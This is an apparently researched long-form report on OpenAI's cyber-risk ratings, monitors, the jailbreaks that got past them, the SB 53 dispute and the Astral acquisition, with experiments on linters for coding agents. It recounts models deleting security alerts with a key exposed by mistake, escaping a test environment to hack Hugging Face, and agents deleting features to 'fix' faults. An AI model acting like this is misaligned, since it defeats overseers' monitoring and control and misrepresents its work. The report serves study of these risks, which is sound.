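OpenAI's models got better at hacking as they got better at coding. In a common test, the capture-the-flag challenge, a model has to break into a deliberately vulnerable system and find a hidden piece of text. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* reports that scores rose from 27% with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November. When GPT-5.2-Codex came out, VentureBeat quoted OpenAI as saying that general improvements "also translate to capability jumps" in fields such as cybersecurity. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model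 OpenAI trained directly to find vulnerabilities, the flaws an attacker can use.

GPT-5.4 brought these abilities into the general model in ChatGPT, so the safeguards had to cover far more people, including many with harmless reasons to ask about passwords or viruses.

### What "High" means

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for dangerous abilities, High and Critical. A model has High cyber capability if it removes the bottlenecks that limit how many attacks people can carry out. It could do this by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the search for useful vulnerabilities and the writing of code that exploits them. The harm OpenAI has in mind is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

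No test measures this directly. OpenAI studied past incidents and concluded that severe harm took three skills, and it has a test for each:

- Capture-the-flag challenges test whether a model can find advanced exploits.
- Cyber Range tests whether it can run an attack from start to finish. It has 15 scenarios on simulated networks, and a model passes a scenario if it succeeds at least once in 16 attempts.
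- CVE-Bench tests consistency. The model has to break into web applications with real vulnerabilities, without seeing their code or a description of the flaw.

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to reach OpenAI's thresholds on all three tests. GPT-5.2-Codex had fallen short on consistency. But the tests are easier than real attacks. The networks in Cyber Range, for example, have no defenders to notice an intruder and respond. OpenAI therefore considers good results necessary for a High rating but not proof of High capability. It had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex could automate cyberattacks from start to finish, but treated the model as High because it couldn't rule that out.

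In one Cyber Range scenario, a model had to notice that a server was running a modified program, find a copy, work out how it functioned and then use its flaw to take over the server. Earlier models succeeded only when OpenAI gave them key details, while GPT-5.3-Codex needed no help. In another scenario, GPT-5.3-Codex set off too many alarms, so it found a key that OpenAI's test system had exposed by mistake and used it to delete the alerts. After OpenAI fixed the mistake, the model failed that scenario.

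The capture-the-flag results are harder to interpret. In its launch post, OpenAI gave GPT-5.3-Codex a score of 77.6%, compared with 67.4% for GPT-5.2-Codex and 67.7% for GPT-5.2. But in the system card of the same day, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.3-Codex only matched GPT-5.2-Codex on professional-level challenges. OpenAI didn't explain the difference. The scoring method may be part of it, because the system card counts a challenge as solved if the model succeeds at least once in 12 attempts. For a model that succeeds in 30% of its attempts, the chance of that is:

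$$1 - 0.7^{12} \approx 0.986$$

A model that is twice as reliable can hardly score higher by the system card's count. If the launch post used a stricter count, it would show a gain in reliability that the system card does not.

### How OpenAI protected GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI trained the model to help with ordinary security work and to refuse harmful requests, such as writing malware or stealing passwords. For risky requests in between, the model was meant to help as much as it safely could.

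In a separate monitoring system, a fast classifier picked out conversations about cybersecurity, and a slower reasoning model then assessed how dangerous they were. OpenAI tested the reasoning model on deliberately difficult examples. It caught 88.8% of the responses it should have caught, but only 24.1% of the responses it flagged were high-risk or harmful. The share of false alarms could be quite different in everyday use, but OpenAI acknowledged accepting more of them to miss fewer dangerous conversations.

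Repeated flags could lead to a human review, a warning or a ban. People who did a lot of high-risk security work had to prove their identity through a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber to keep the model's full abilities. The programme was meant for legitimate defenders, such as companies that test their clients' systems by trying to break into them.

OpenAI also sent some risky requests to the less capable GPT-5.2. This caused trouble because users didn't always know. In *Ask HN*, a post on the forum Hacker News, a Pro subscriber shared a log from 12 February in which GPT-5.2 had answered a request meant for GPT-5.3-Codex. The subscriber had noticed only that Codex was slower and felt different. On OpenAI's forum, another user complained that false alarms were locking people out. OpenAI planned to notify the users it rerouted and show them how to verify their identity.

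Determined testers could get past the monitor. Teams working for OpenAI spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks, methods that get forbidden answers to many different requests, and found six that worked on every test example. The UK government's AI Security Institute developed a universal jailbreak in about ten hours, which succeeded on 78% of a set of forbidden requests with up to 200 tries for each. OpenAI judged the remaining risk acceptable, partly because someone who beat one safeguard could still trigger the others and lose their account. That argument is weaker for someone who needs only a single answer.

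### What GPT-5.4 kept and changed

GPT-5.4 was OpenAI's first general-purpose model with the safeguards for High cyber capability. It was about as good at hacking as the specialist:

| Test | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (breaking into web applications) | 90% | 86% |
| Cyber Range (whole attacks on simulated networks) | 80% | 73% |
| Irregular: attacks on networks | 86% | 88% |
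| Irregular: finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | 72% | 73% |
| Irregular: avoiding detection | 53% | 48% |
| Irregular: long scenarios solved (CyScenarioBench) | none | 5 of 11 |

The two gaps in OpenAI's own tests are small. On Cyber Range, the models differ by one scenario, in which the attacker must get around a firewall. The gap on CVE-Bench is about four of 102 attempts. GPT-5.4 scored 88% on capture-the-flag challenges, but that figure uses the generous 12-attempt count and may not be comparable with the 77.6% from February.

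The last row, CyScenarioBench, shows a clearer difference. It tests whether a model can plan an attack with many stages and recover when something goes wrong. GPT-5.4 solved five challenges, but succeeded in only 11% of its attempts on average. Irregular ran GPT-5.3-Codex in Codex's command-line program and may have used another harness for GPT-5.4, which could explain some of the gap. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.4-Thinking Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that the model still did worse when it had to stay coherent over a long attack, and called the High rating a conservative choice.

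OpenAI kept the safety training, the two-stage monitor, the account reviews and Trusted Access, but it no longer switched users to a weaker model. How it handled a risky request now depended on whether it kept the customer's data. Some business customers have zero data retention, which means OpenAI doesn't store their prompts and answers. Because it can't study these conversations later, it used automatic classifiers to block high-risk messages from these customers unless they had joined Trusted Access. For everyone else, it monitored use and took action against offending accounts afterwards.

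In the launch post, OpenAI admitted that the blocking would produce some false positives while it improved the classifiers. A block stops the user's work, which makes it worse in one way than a weaker answer, but it is easier to notice than a silent change of model. OpenAI also trained GPT-5.4 to make fewer unnecessary refusals. It found that the model had very little ability to control its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, which makes that reasoning more useful for spotting misbehaviour.

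The smaller GPT-5.4 mini did not get a High rating, although it scored only 7 points lower than GPT-5.4 on capture-the-flag challenges and 3 points lower on CVE-Bench. OpenAI published no Cyber Range score for it, so outsiders can't tell how it compared on whole attacks.

Soon after OpenAI stopped making separate coding models, it had a separate model for security work. Penligent, a security company, describes this model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, as a version with fewer restrictions for a narrower group of vetted users. OpenAI could therefore keep stricter limits on the general model while still making its abilities available to defenders.

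### The dispute over California's safety law

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, and forbids misleading statements about compliance. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI broke the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards its own framework required, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

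The missing safeguards were the ones against misalignment, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions, rather than the ones against malicious customers. A model that is good at hacking might get around the controls on OpenAI's own computers, so the framework calls for safeguards against misalignment when OpenAI uses models with High cyber capability internally on a large scale.

OpenAI replied that GPT-5.3-Codex didn't need these safeguards. In the system card, it called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had meant to require them only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction. OpenAI told Nolan that the model had not shown this ability and that the company was confident it complied with SB 53.

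The wording of the framework supports the critics' reading. Its table mentions long-range autonomy in the column describing the risk, but the column of required safeguards doesn't make misalignment safeguards conditional on it. OpenAI's reading makes some sense, since a safeguard against a risk matters less if the risk can't arise. But a reader of the framework would not have known that the requirement was conditional, and OpenAI clarified this only in the document that accompanied the new model.

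The evidence on autonomy is mixed. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test for autonomy and relied on substitutes such as Terminal-Bench, on which GPT-5.3-Codex had just set a record. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model make progress on hard security problems after tens of hours of work, and OpenAI wrote that the Cyber Range results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". But the model solved none of Irregular's long scenarios and sometimes stopped before finishing shorter ones. For GPT-5.4, OpenAI again cited the limited ability of similar models to pursue a goal for long.

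Gallagher, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the Midas Project's own account, makes the broader complaint that no independent body can settle such a dispute before a model comes out. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is very little for a company of OpenAI's size. In February, California's attorney general, who enforces the law, would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

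The argument resumed in July, when OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. They had reportedly worked on their own for days. In Nolan (2026), *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …*, Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, says the models clearly had long-range autonomy and asks where the safeguards were.

In September, the group alleged at least three more violations, over the preview of GPT-5.6, its full release and GPT-6 Astra. In a new framework published in May, OpenAI had promised a risk tier for each model in four areas, including loss of control, but it had not published any for these releases, according to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI again said it was confident that it complied.

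On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (California Attorney General's Office) bases its claims on the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, so the case does not directly continue the February complaint. But Bonta also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies. OpenAI responded that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

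### From High to Critical

The next level on OpenAI's scale is Critical. A model reaches this level if it can find unknown vulnerabilities of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and write working exploits for them without human help. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal. OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt development of such a model until it has specified suitable safeguards.

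In August, OpenAI announced that a coming model, Astra, had reached this level and paused some internal work on the model until it had stronger security controls, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra seven months after its first High rating. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that, in expert-led tests, the model found unknown vulnerabilities in a web browser and in the core of an operating system, and built working exploits. OpenAI also reported that monitoring the model's chain of thought had become substantially less effective.

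## What do Astral's tools do, and do they help coding agents?

Astral's tools install the libraries a Python project needs, flag mistakes in its code and check its types. A coding agent can run all of them and read their error messages. Experiments with similar tools show that models are good at removing the problems a tool reports, but sometimes break a working program while doing so. The code also doesn't always get better in other ways.

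### uv

Libraries in a Python project often depend on other libraries, and uv has to choose versions of them all that work together. This is hard because a Python project can use only one version of a library at a time. When two libraries need different versions of the same library, Cargo, Rust's package manager, can install both side by side, according to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook.

Suppose a project needs two libraries, a and b, in any version. Version 2 of a works only with version 1 of a third library, c, while version 2 of b works only with version 2 of c. Astral's *Resolver internals* uses this conflict to explain what uv does:

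1. uv starts with a, because the project lists it first, and takes the newest version, a 2.
2. It takes b 2 and finds that no version of c suits both.
3. It traces the conflict to a 2 and b 2, and records that they can't go together.
4. It returns to the point where it had chosen only a 2, and tries an older version of b.

If b 1 works with c 1, uv selects a 2, b 1 and c 1. If no combination works, it uses the conflicts it has recorded to build an error message that names the clashing libraries. That helps an agent as much as a person, since either would otherwise have to guess which requirement to change. After the same two libraries have clashed five times, uv changes the order in which it chooses their versions, to avoid trying dozens of versions that can't work.

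uv rarely has to go back and try different versions of packages, though in theory a package manager may have to try every combination. The slowest part of the job is loading information about the packages. uv saves time here by assuming that all builds of one version need the same libraries. Version 2.3.2 of numpy, a library for numerical work, has 73 builds for different systems, and uv makes one request for their requirements instead of 73.

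uv writes its choices to a lock file, which lists the exact version of every library. A colleague's computer or a test server can then install the same set. One lock file covers Windows, macOS and Linux, and several versions of Python. Sometimes no single choice fits them all. A project may need numpy 2 on Python 3.11 and later, but numpy 1 on older versions. uv then splits the problem, solves each part and records both answers. The next time it runs, it prefers the versions already in the lock file, so an agent that adds one library is unlikely to upgrade ten others by accident.

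All projects on a computer share one cache, so if two of them need the same version of a library, uv downloads it once. In the Talk Python podcast interview *Astral joins OpenAI* (2026), Marsh described a change that would let the cache store a file only once even if many versions of a package contain it.

uv can install Python itself, too. It uses python-build-standalone, a project that publishes ready-built copies of CPython, the standard version of the language. An ordinary build of CPython expects to stay in the folder where someone installed it. Astral changes the build process so that the result runs from any folder, and uv only has to download it and unpack it. Nobody has to compile Python, and uv works on a computer that has no Python at all. Astral maintains these builds, so OpenAI now controls them.

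### Ruff

Ruff turns a Python file into a syntax tree, a structure that identifies the parts of the code, such as imports, functions and conditions. Each Ruff rule describes a pattern in the tree that is probably a mistake or poor style. Rule F401, for example, finds libraries that a file imports but never uses. Ruff doesn't run the program, so it can check code that is unfinished or unsafe to run.

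`ruff check` prints the file, line, column, rule code and a short message for every match. Developers choose which rules to apply, one by one or in families such as F, which covers likely errors.

Ruff can also fix many of the problems it finds. It divides these fixes into safe ones, which keep the program's behaviour the same, and unsafe ones, which might not. Astral's *The Ruff Linter* gives the example of an unsafe fix that replaces `list(items)[0]`, which builds a whole list just to get its first item, with `next(iter(items))`, which takes only the first item. On a series of almost 100 million numbers, the change reduced the time from 1.69 seconds to 71 billionths of a second. But if there are no items, the two versions raise different errors, which could break code that relies on the old one. Ruff therefore makes this change only if the programmer asks for unsafe fixes.

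Safe fixes are useful to agents because they cost almost no tokens. The model requests one command, and Ruff makes all the changes itself.

### ty

Python reports a value of the wrong type only when the program reaches the line that uses it. Programmers can add annotations that declare, for example, that a function takes a whole number, and a type checker looks for code that breaks these declarations. ty also infers many types that programmers haven't annotated.

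Marsh shows this with a function that ranks runners by time. Each runner has the fields `name` and `seconds`. The function adds one more runner to the list, then sorts the list by `second` instead of `seconds`. ty infers from the rest of the list that the new entry is a runner and applies that type inside the sorting instruction. It then reports that runners have no field called `second` and suggests `seconds`. Of the eight type checkers Astral tried on this example, only ty both found the mistake and accepted the corrected function.

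ty also keeps track of which results depend on which parts of the code. If a programmer changes a calculation inside a function, ty has to recheck that function but not the code that calls it. If the function now returns text instead of a number, ty rechecks the callers as well. This makes updates very fast in an editor, where ty stays running in the background. An agent that types `ty check` at the command line gets less out of it, because each command starts ty afresh.

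By the time ty 1.0 came out in December, OpenAI had moved many millions of lines of Python to it. The median check became 24 times faster, and peak memory use fell by 73%.

In Astral's own benchmarks, ty was the fastest checker on 16 of 18 open-source projects. On average, it was 1.46 times as fast as Pyrefly, a checker from Meta, and 3.56 times as fast as Zuban, another recent competitor. Astral also reports that ty raised 14 false alarms and missed 13 errors on a standard set of tests for Python type checkers, while the older checker mypy raised 190 false alarms and missed 109 errors. Marsh calls these tests an imperfect guide to how well a checker does on real code.

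An outside test supports the speed claim, at least against the older checkers. In *ty 1.0 vs. Pyrefly vs. Zuban vs. Pyright vs. mypy*, Aleinikov (2026) ran the tools on the same 17,999 lines of Python. ty took 0.042 seconds, mypy 1.015 seconds and Microsoft's Pyright 3.148 seconds. Zuban used the least memory. Aleinikov recommends keeping mypy for projects that depend on its plugins, such as those for the web framework Django.

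### Speed and popularity

All three tools are fast partly because they are written in Rust. A compiler turns a Rust program into machine code before it runs, whereas a Python program usually needs an interpreter to work through its instructions each time. Rust also makes it easier to use all of a computer's processor cores at once and gives programmers close control over memory. *Presto Python* (Vervloesem, 2026) reports that uv is typically 10 to 100 times as fast as pip, Python's traditional installer, and credits both Rust and clever caching. An early PyPI description, *Ruff*, claimed the same speed advantage for Ruff over the linters of the time and noted that it skips files that haven't changed since the last run.

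Rust can't be the whole explanation, though, because Pyrefly and Zuban are also written in Rust, and ty still beat both on most of Astral's test projects.

Speed matters more to an agent than to a person who checks their code a few times a day. An agent that made 100 edits to Aleinikov's project and checked the types after each would wait about four seconds in total with ty, 1 minute 42 seconds with mypy and more than five minutes with Pyright. But the model would probably take far longer to write the edits, so a faster checker shortens the job only a little on a project of this size. On a codebase like OpenAI's, the time saved is large enough to determine whether checking every edit is practical.

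uv is the most popular of the three. Willison (2026), in *Thoughts on OpenAI acquiring Astral and uv/ruff/ty*, gives a figure of more than 126 million downloads in the month before the deal. Marsh published these figures for the type checkers, counting downloads from PyPI, the main public store of Python packages:

| Type checker | October 2025 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| mypy | 55.2 million | 198.7 million | 3.6 times |
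| Pyright (Python version) | 14.4 million | 50.2 million | 3.5 times |
| ty | 1.7 million | 49.6 million | 29 times |
| Pyrefly | 394,000 | 10.1 million | 26 times |
| Zuban | 13,911 | 258,082 | 19 times |

Download counts don't show how many people use a tool, because a server that tests a project after every change may download its tools each time, and one busy company can account for thousands of downloads a day. Even downloads of mypy, an old tool, more than tripled in a year, so some of the growth probably comes from more automatic installation. Astral's survey of the 25,000 most-downloaded Python packages is a better guide to adoption. Of the projects that used a type checker, 11.6% used ty. Among those started in the past year, the share was 22.6%, close to Pyright's 26.0% but far behind mypy's 62.9%.

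### An agent fixes a bug

Imagine an online shop that promises free shipping on orders of €50 or more. A customer complains that an order of exactly €50 cost €4.95 to ship. The programmer passes the complaint to a coding agent. The model guesses that the limit in the code is out of date, so it rewrites the file to read the limit from the shop's settings, with all prices in cents:

```python
import json
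import os

from dotenv import load_dotenv

load_dotenv()

def ships_free(total: int, limit: int) -> bool:
    return total > limit

def shipping_cost(total: int) -> int:
    limit = os.environ["FREE_SHIPPING_LIMIT"]
    return 0 if ships_free(total, limit) else 495
```

This version has four faults, and each check finds a different one:

| Command | Text that returns to the model (shortened) | What the model does |
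|---|---|---|
| `uv run python shop.py` | `ModuleNotFoundError: No module named 'dotenv'` | Adds the missing library with `uv add python-dotenv` |
| `ruff check` | `shop.py:1:8: F401 [*] json imported but unused` | Runs `ruff check --fix`, which deletes line 1 |
| `ty check` | `error[invalid-argument-type]`: expected `int`, found `str` | Converts the setting to a number with `int(...)` |
| `uv run pytest` | `assert 495 == 0`, where 495 is `shipping_cost(5000)` | Changes `>` to `>=` |

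`uv run` makes sure the installed libraries match the lock file, then starts the program. The error in the first row comes from Python, and uv fixes it by choosing a version of the new library that is compatible with the others and adding it to the lock file. Codex's sandbox has no network access by default, so the agent may need the user's permission to download the library.

The unused import in the second row is harmless, but it would confuse the next person to read the file. The third fault would crash the shop at the first order, because settings always arrive as text and Python can't compare text with a number. ty found this fault without running the program, and starting the program didn't reveal it because nothing had called `shipping_cost` yet.

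Only the test catches the bug that the customer complained about. The code `total > limit` is valid Python with the right types, so neither Ruff nor ty can detect that the shop meant "€50 or more". A linter and a type checker can help remove the model's other mistakes, but someone still has to write down what the program should do.

*ExecCritic* (2026) describes a real case of this kind from the documentation program Sphinx. Sphinx split the description of a function's parameter at the wrong comma, which produced the garbled text `str) name (dict(str,)`. An agent first tried to fix this by changing an unrelated part of the program. *ExecCritic* then gave the agent a failing test that showed the correct text next to the garbled text, and the agent moved to the right part of the code.

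Type checkers can be used in the same sort of loop. *Automated Type Annotation in Python Using Large Language Models* (2025) has a model add type annotations to a program, then runs mypy. If mypy finds errors, the model receives the exact error messages, including the line numbers and the expected and actual types.

### Does the feedback improve the code?

An early test came in 2024 with SWE-agent, a research agent from Princeton University. Its editor used a linter to reject changes with basic errors, such as bad indentation, and showed the model what was wrong. Using GPT-4 Turbo, the agent solved 18.0% of 300 real programming tasks with the linter and 15.0% without it. The difference of nine tasks is too small to be sure that the linter helped.

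In *Static Analysis as a Feedback Loop* (2025), Blyth, Licorish and colleagues found much larger effects on code quality. They had GPT-4o write programs for 470 Python tasks, then checked them with the linter Pylint and the security checker Bandit. They showed the model some of the problems, each marked at the line where it occurred, and had it try again, up to ten times. The system normally accepted a new version only if it passed the task's tests and had no more problems than the last one, with security flaws counting most. The share of programs with security problems fell from over 40% to 13%, and the share with readability problems fell from over 80% to 11%.

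But Pylint and Bandit determined what the model worked on and also scored the results, so the result shows mainly that the model could satisfy those tools. In one published example, Bandit warned that a database query was open to attack because the program pasted a table name into it. GPT-4o replaced the name with a placeholder, a standard defence, and the paper counts the problem as solved. But SQLite, which the example uses, doesn't accept placeholders for table names, so the new function would fail every time.

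Kadam (2026), in *Beyond Passing Tests*, separated the effect of the feedback from the effect of extra attempts. A model that gets three rounds of feedback has four chances to write good code, and it might do better with four chances anyway. Kadam therefore compared the feedback loop with a simpler method, in which the model writes four separate programs and a ranking based partly on the same checkers picks the best. These are the results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5:

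| Measure | One attempt | Feedback loop | Best of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs with a security warning | 42.7% | 13.8% | 31.2% |
| Web services that work and survive attacks (BaxBench) | 58.5% | 61.5% | 60.5% |
| Short programs that are correct and secure (CWEval) | 74.9% | 79.9% | 78.2% |
| Correct solutions to small problems (HumanEval+) | 96.4% | 90.2% | 98.1% |

The feedback loop removed about two thirds of the security warnings, far more than picking the best of four did. But the two methods did about equally well on BaxBench and CWEval, which test whether programs are both correct and secure. The three other models in the experiment showed the same pattern. Opus 5.5 also graded all the code for quality, and it gave code from the feedback loop lower marks than the best of four, whichever model had written it. A second grader, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, gave the feedback loop's code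 clearly lower marks for three of the four models. The share of HumanEval+ problems that Opus 5.5 solved was about 8 percentage points lower with the feedback loop than with the best of four.

The loss on HumanEval+ may exaggerate the harm from feedback. The models have probably seen these problems in training, and Opus 5.5 was already close to a perfect score. On programming contests held after the models' training ended, Kadam found no clear loss from feedback, but could have missed a drop of less than about six points.

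For *LintEval*, Deng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) collected 13,061 short C++, Python and Java programs that passed all their tests but had linter warnings, about 13 warnings each. They asked models to remove the warnings without changing what the programs did. GPT-5.4 mini removed a net 90% of the warnings in programs that still worked, but almost a third of the programs no longer passed their tests. GPT-5.2 did about the same. Automatic repair tools, including `ruff check --fix` for Python, broke fewer programs (24%) but removed only 26% of the warnings.

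The models in this test had one try and couldn't run anything. An agent that ran the tests after each repair would notice most of the damage and could undo it. In addition, two thirds of the warnings were about style, where the benefit of a repair is small and any breakage outweighs it.

Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026) found in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* that when a warning contradicts the user's request, models tend to follow the warning and break the program. The researchers recommend filtering out such warnings first. Feedback worked best with capable models and with problems that a small, local change could fix.

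The strongest results come from rules that a model can't work out from the code. Wynter (2026), in *Fixed or Deleted?*, planted 31 faults in proposed changes to ten open-source projects. Many of them broke a rule of the project, such as which parts of the program may use which others. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, tried to repair each change five times alone and five times with a list of findings from a commercial checker. A repair counted only if the code compiled and the new feature was still there:

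| Model | Repaired alone | Repaired with findings | Cost alone | Cost with findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (small) | 26% | 69% | $0.18 | $0.42 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (medium) | 46% | 90% | $0.06 | $0.17 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (large) | 45% | 93% | $0.91 | $1.73 |

With the checker's findings, the medium model repaired twice as many changes as the large model did without them, at about a fifth of the cost. Wynter's company sells the checker, and the agents without the findings had a vaguer task because they had to find the faults as well as fix them. Still, every model gained more than 40 points with the findings, which is too large a difference to dismiss.

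The experiment is less encouraging for general-purpose tools like Astral's. Nine free checkers, including standard linters and compilers, found only 8 of the 31 faults. When a fault was visible in the code itself, such as a call that still used a renamed function's old name, the models working alone repaired it in at least 14 of 15 attempts. Linters and type checkers are best at finding faults of this kind, so they may add least where a strong model already does well, though running them is still cheaper than having the model reread the code.

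Wynter also found that agents could remove a fault by deleting the feature that contained it. Working alone, Fable did this in 44 of its 125 attempts. The commercial checker looks for deleted files and reports them to the agent, and Fable never deleted a feature this way when that check was on. Ruff would report no error in such a case, because an empty file has no unused imports.

None of these experiments tested Codex with Ruff and ty. They make it likely that the tools help an agent produce tidier code with fewer simple errors, provided it also runs the tests. They don't show that the agent would solve many more tasks.

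### Should the tools be part of the agent?

Codex, like any other agent with a command line, could run uv, Ruff and ty before OpenAI bought Astral. A programmer only had to install them and tell the agent to use them. Michael Kennedy, who interviewed Marsh for Talk Python, has his agent run Ruff to catch more of its own mistakes.

Willison agrees that fast linting and type checking can improve an agent's code, but he doubts that building the tools into the agent would work much better than telling it when to run them. He adds that he may lack the imagination to see how it could. Wynter's results somewhat support his doubt, since Claude Code made large gains with an outside checker it used through MCP.

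Marsh sees more to gain from designing the model, the harness and the tools together. He told Kennedy that Astral had been asking how its tools should change now that so many of its users build software with agents, and that the question was easier to explore if one company could design all three. This was one of several reasons for the deal.

He gave no example of such a design, but there are some plausible ones. A harness could keep ty running in the background, as an editor does, and automatically give the model any new errors after every edit. Marsh wrote in December that Astral plans to use ty's fast updates outside editors. OpenAI could also train a model with the tools available, as it trained its Codex models with the harness.

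*Does a Language Server Save Tokens for Coding Agents?* (Xu, 2026) shows why training might matter. ty is both a type checker and a language server, a program that can tell an editor exactly where a function is defined and used. Xu gave three Claude models a language server and ordinary text search. The models used the language server at most 6% of the time when they had to find the file that needed changing, but for about half of their searches when they had to list every place that called a function.

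On that second task, Claude Opus 4.8 returned no false results when it had only the language server, while about a quarter of its results from text search were false. But it missed a third of the real ones either way, and it used 19% more tokens with the language server. The language server helped most with functions that have common names, which also turn up in comments and unrelated code. Xu concluded that a model needs to learn when each tool is worth using, and suggested training it to do so instead of just adding the tool. The study was small and didn't include ty or any OpenAI model.

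So far, Astral has connected its tools to each other more visibly than to Codex. *Bringing uv and ty together* (Sklenka, 2026) describes an experimental link between uv and ty that Astral released in October. A type checker like ty may report false errors if a project's libraries aren't installed, because it needs them to know what types their functions use. The new command `uv check` installs the libraries and then runs ty on the project. It takes the version of ty from the lock file, so everyone on the project gets the same results. Astral plans to add Ruff to the same command.

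The link also helps with single-file scripts, which agents often write for small jobs. A script can list the libraries it needs at the top of the file. ty can now read that list and have uv prepare a separate environment for each script. This feature is off by default because installing a library can run code written by strangers.

In the shipping example, `uv check` would replace `ty check`, and later `ruff check` too. The agent would need fewer commands and would be less likely to check its code against the wrong libraries. But Claude Code can run `uv check` as easily as Codex can, so this improvement to the tools doesn't show whether they belong inside the agent.

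An experiment could settle this by comparing a model that is told to run the tools with the same model in a harness that runs them after every edit. Researchers were still planning a simpler comparison in August, when *Loop Engineering* (2026) proposed testing agents with and without feedback from code checkers.

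## Why did OpenAI buy Astral?

The purchase gave OpenAI the engineers who write Astral's tools and control over what they work on next. OpenAI already used the tools, which are free, and could have kept using them without buying the company. It presented the deal as a step towards a Codex that takes part in every stage of software development. Competition with Anthropic probably added some urgency. For Astral, the sale removed the need to build a business around free software.

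### Terms and dates

OpenAI and Astral announced the deal on 19 March 2026. Neither disclosed the price, as Swagath (2026) noted in *OpenAI to expand Codex with Astral acquisition amid AI rivalry*. The deal still needed regulatory approval and hadn't closed, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Acquire Startup Astral, Expanding Push Into Coding* (2026) reported, although some headlines said that OpenAI had already acquired Astral.

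The exact closing date does not seem to be public. Marsh told Talk Python on 2 June that his team had joined OpenAI about a month earlier, which would mean early May, six or seven weeks after the announcement. A 19 June notice from Gunderson Dettmer (2026), the law firm that represented Astral, gives no closing date or price.

Marsh has said little about the negotiations. He signed the letter of intent, an early and mostly non-binding agreement, at his niece's birthday party. Kennedy, his interviewer, noticed a dip in work on uv around the middle of February, and Marsh agreed that the whole company had probably been very distracted for a while. If the talks caused the dip, they were under way within two weeks of the release of GPT-5.3-Codex.

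### OpenAI's reasons

In its announcement, OpenAI said it wanted Codex to go beyond generating code and help plan changes, edit projects, run tools, check the results and maintain software over time. Astral's three main tools help with several of these tasks, but not with planning changes.

Codex could already run all three of Astral's tools. OpenAI said it would explore closer connections between the tools and the agent after the deal closed, but it didn't name a feature or a date. The announcement therefore explains why such tools matter to Codex, but is less clear about why OpenAI had to own them.

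OpenAI also pointed to the growth of Codex, which had more than 2 million weekly users in March, three times as many as at the start of the year. Total usage had grown fivefold, so the average user was doing about two thirds more with it. The number of users kept rising:

| Date in 2026 | People using Codex each week |
|---|---|
| Start of the year | about 700,000 (a third of the March figure) |
| 19 March | more than 2 million |
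| April | 3 million |
| 11 June | more than 5 million |

The April figure comes from Quartz (2026). In June, OpenAI said the number of users had grown 400% "from earlier this year". That implies a starting point of about a million users, so the growth was probably measured from a later week than in the March comparison.

These numbers show that OpenAI had good reason to invest in Codex, since any improvement would reach a fast-growing group of customers. They do less to explain why it bought Astral. The number of Codex users tripled before the deal, and by June OpenAI was describing Codex as a product for many kinds of work. Someone who uses it to analyse a market or prepare a report may never see a Python type checker.

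### Marsh's reasons

In Astral's announcement, Marsh wrote that AI was rapidly changing how people build software, and that he could do most for programmers by working where the change was happening, which he believed was Codex. Founders often give reasons like these when they sell a company, but he was more specific on the podcast in June.

He began there with OpenAI's own programmers. The company writes a lot of Python and Rust, and Astral makes Python tools in Rust. OpenAI already used those tools heavily. Astral could now see where they fell short in a very large and varied body of code, fix the problems and release the improvements to everyone. Before the sale, Astral had tested ty mainly on its own code, mostly a moderately sized project.

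One of OpenAI's strongest motives may have been to speed up its own work, though its announcement did not mention this. Faster tools save time for OpenAI's engineers and their agents even if Codex customers never get a new feature. Some teams at OpenAI used ty before the purchase, and the company's later move to it made type checks much faster. OpenAI could have tried the switch without buying Astral, but having Astral's engineers on staff meant they could fix any problems that came up.

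Marsh also thought that OpenAI respected what a small team had achieved and expected the team to do more with greater resources. The chance to design the tools together with the models and the harness also attracted him.

Marsh's other reasons came from running a company. As an independent business, Astral had to choose projects that fitted its commercial plans, and it worked almost entirely on Python. At OpenAI, he no longer had to work out how each project would make money, and his team could try building tools for Rust programmers, for example. He said he was probably working as much as before, but with less stress. He had also felt a growing responsibility for employees with families who had joined him, and was glad to give them a good outcome.

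Marsh had been at OpenAI for a month when he said this, and he told Kennedy there was a lot about the deal he couldn't discuss. He also had reason to speak well of his new employer. Still, his account of the pressure to make money fits what Astral had published about its business before the sale.

### Astral's business before the sale

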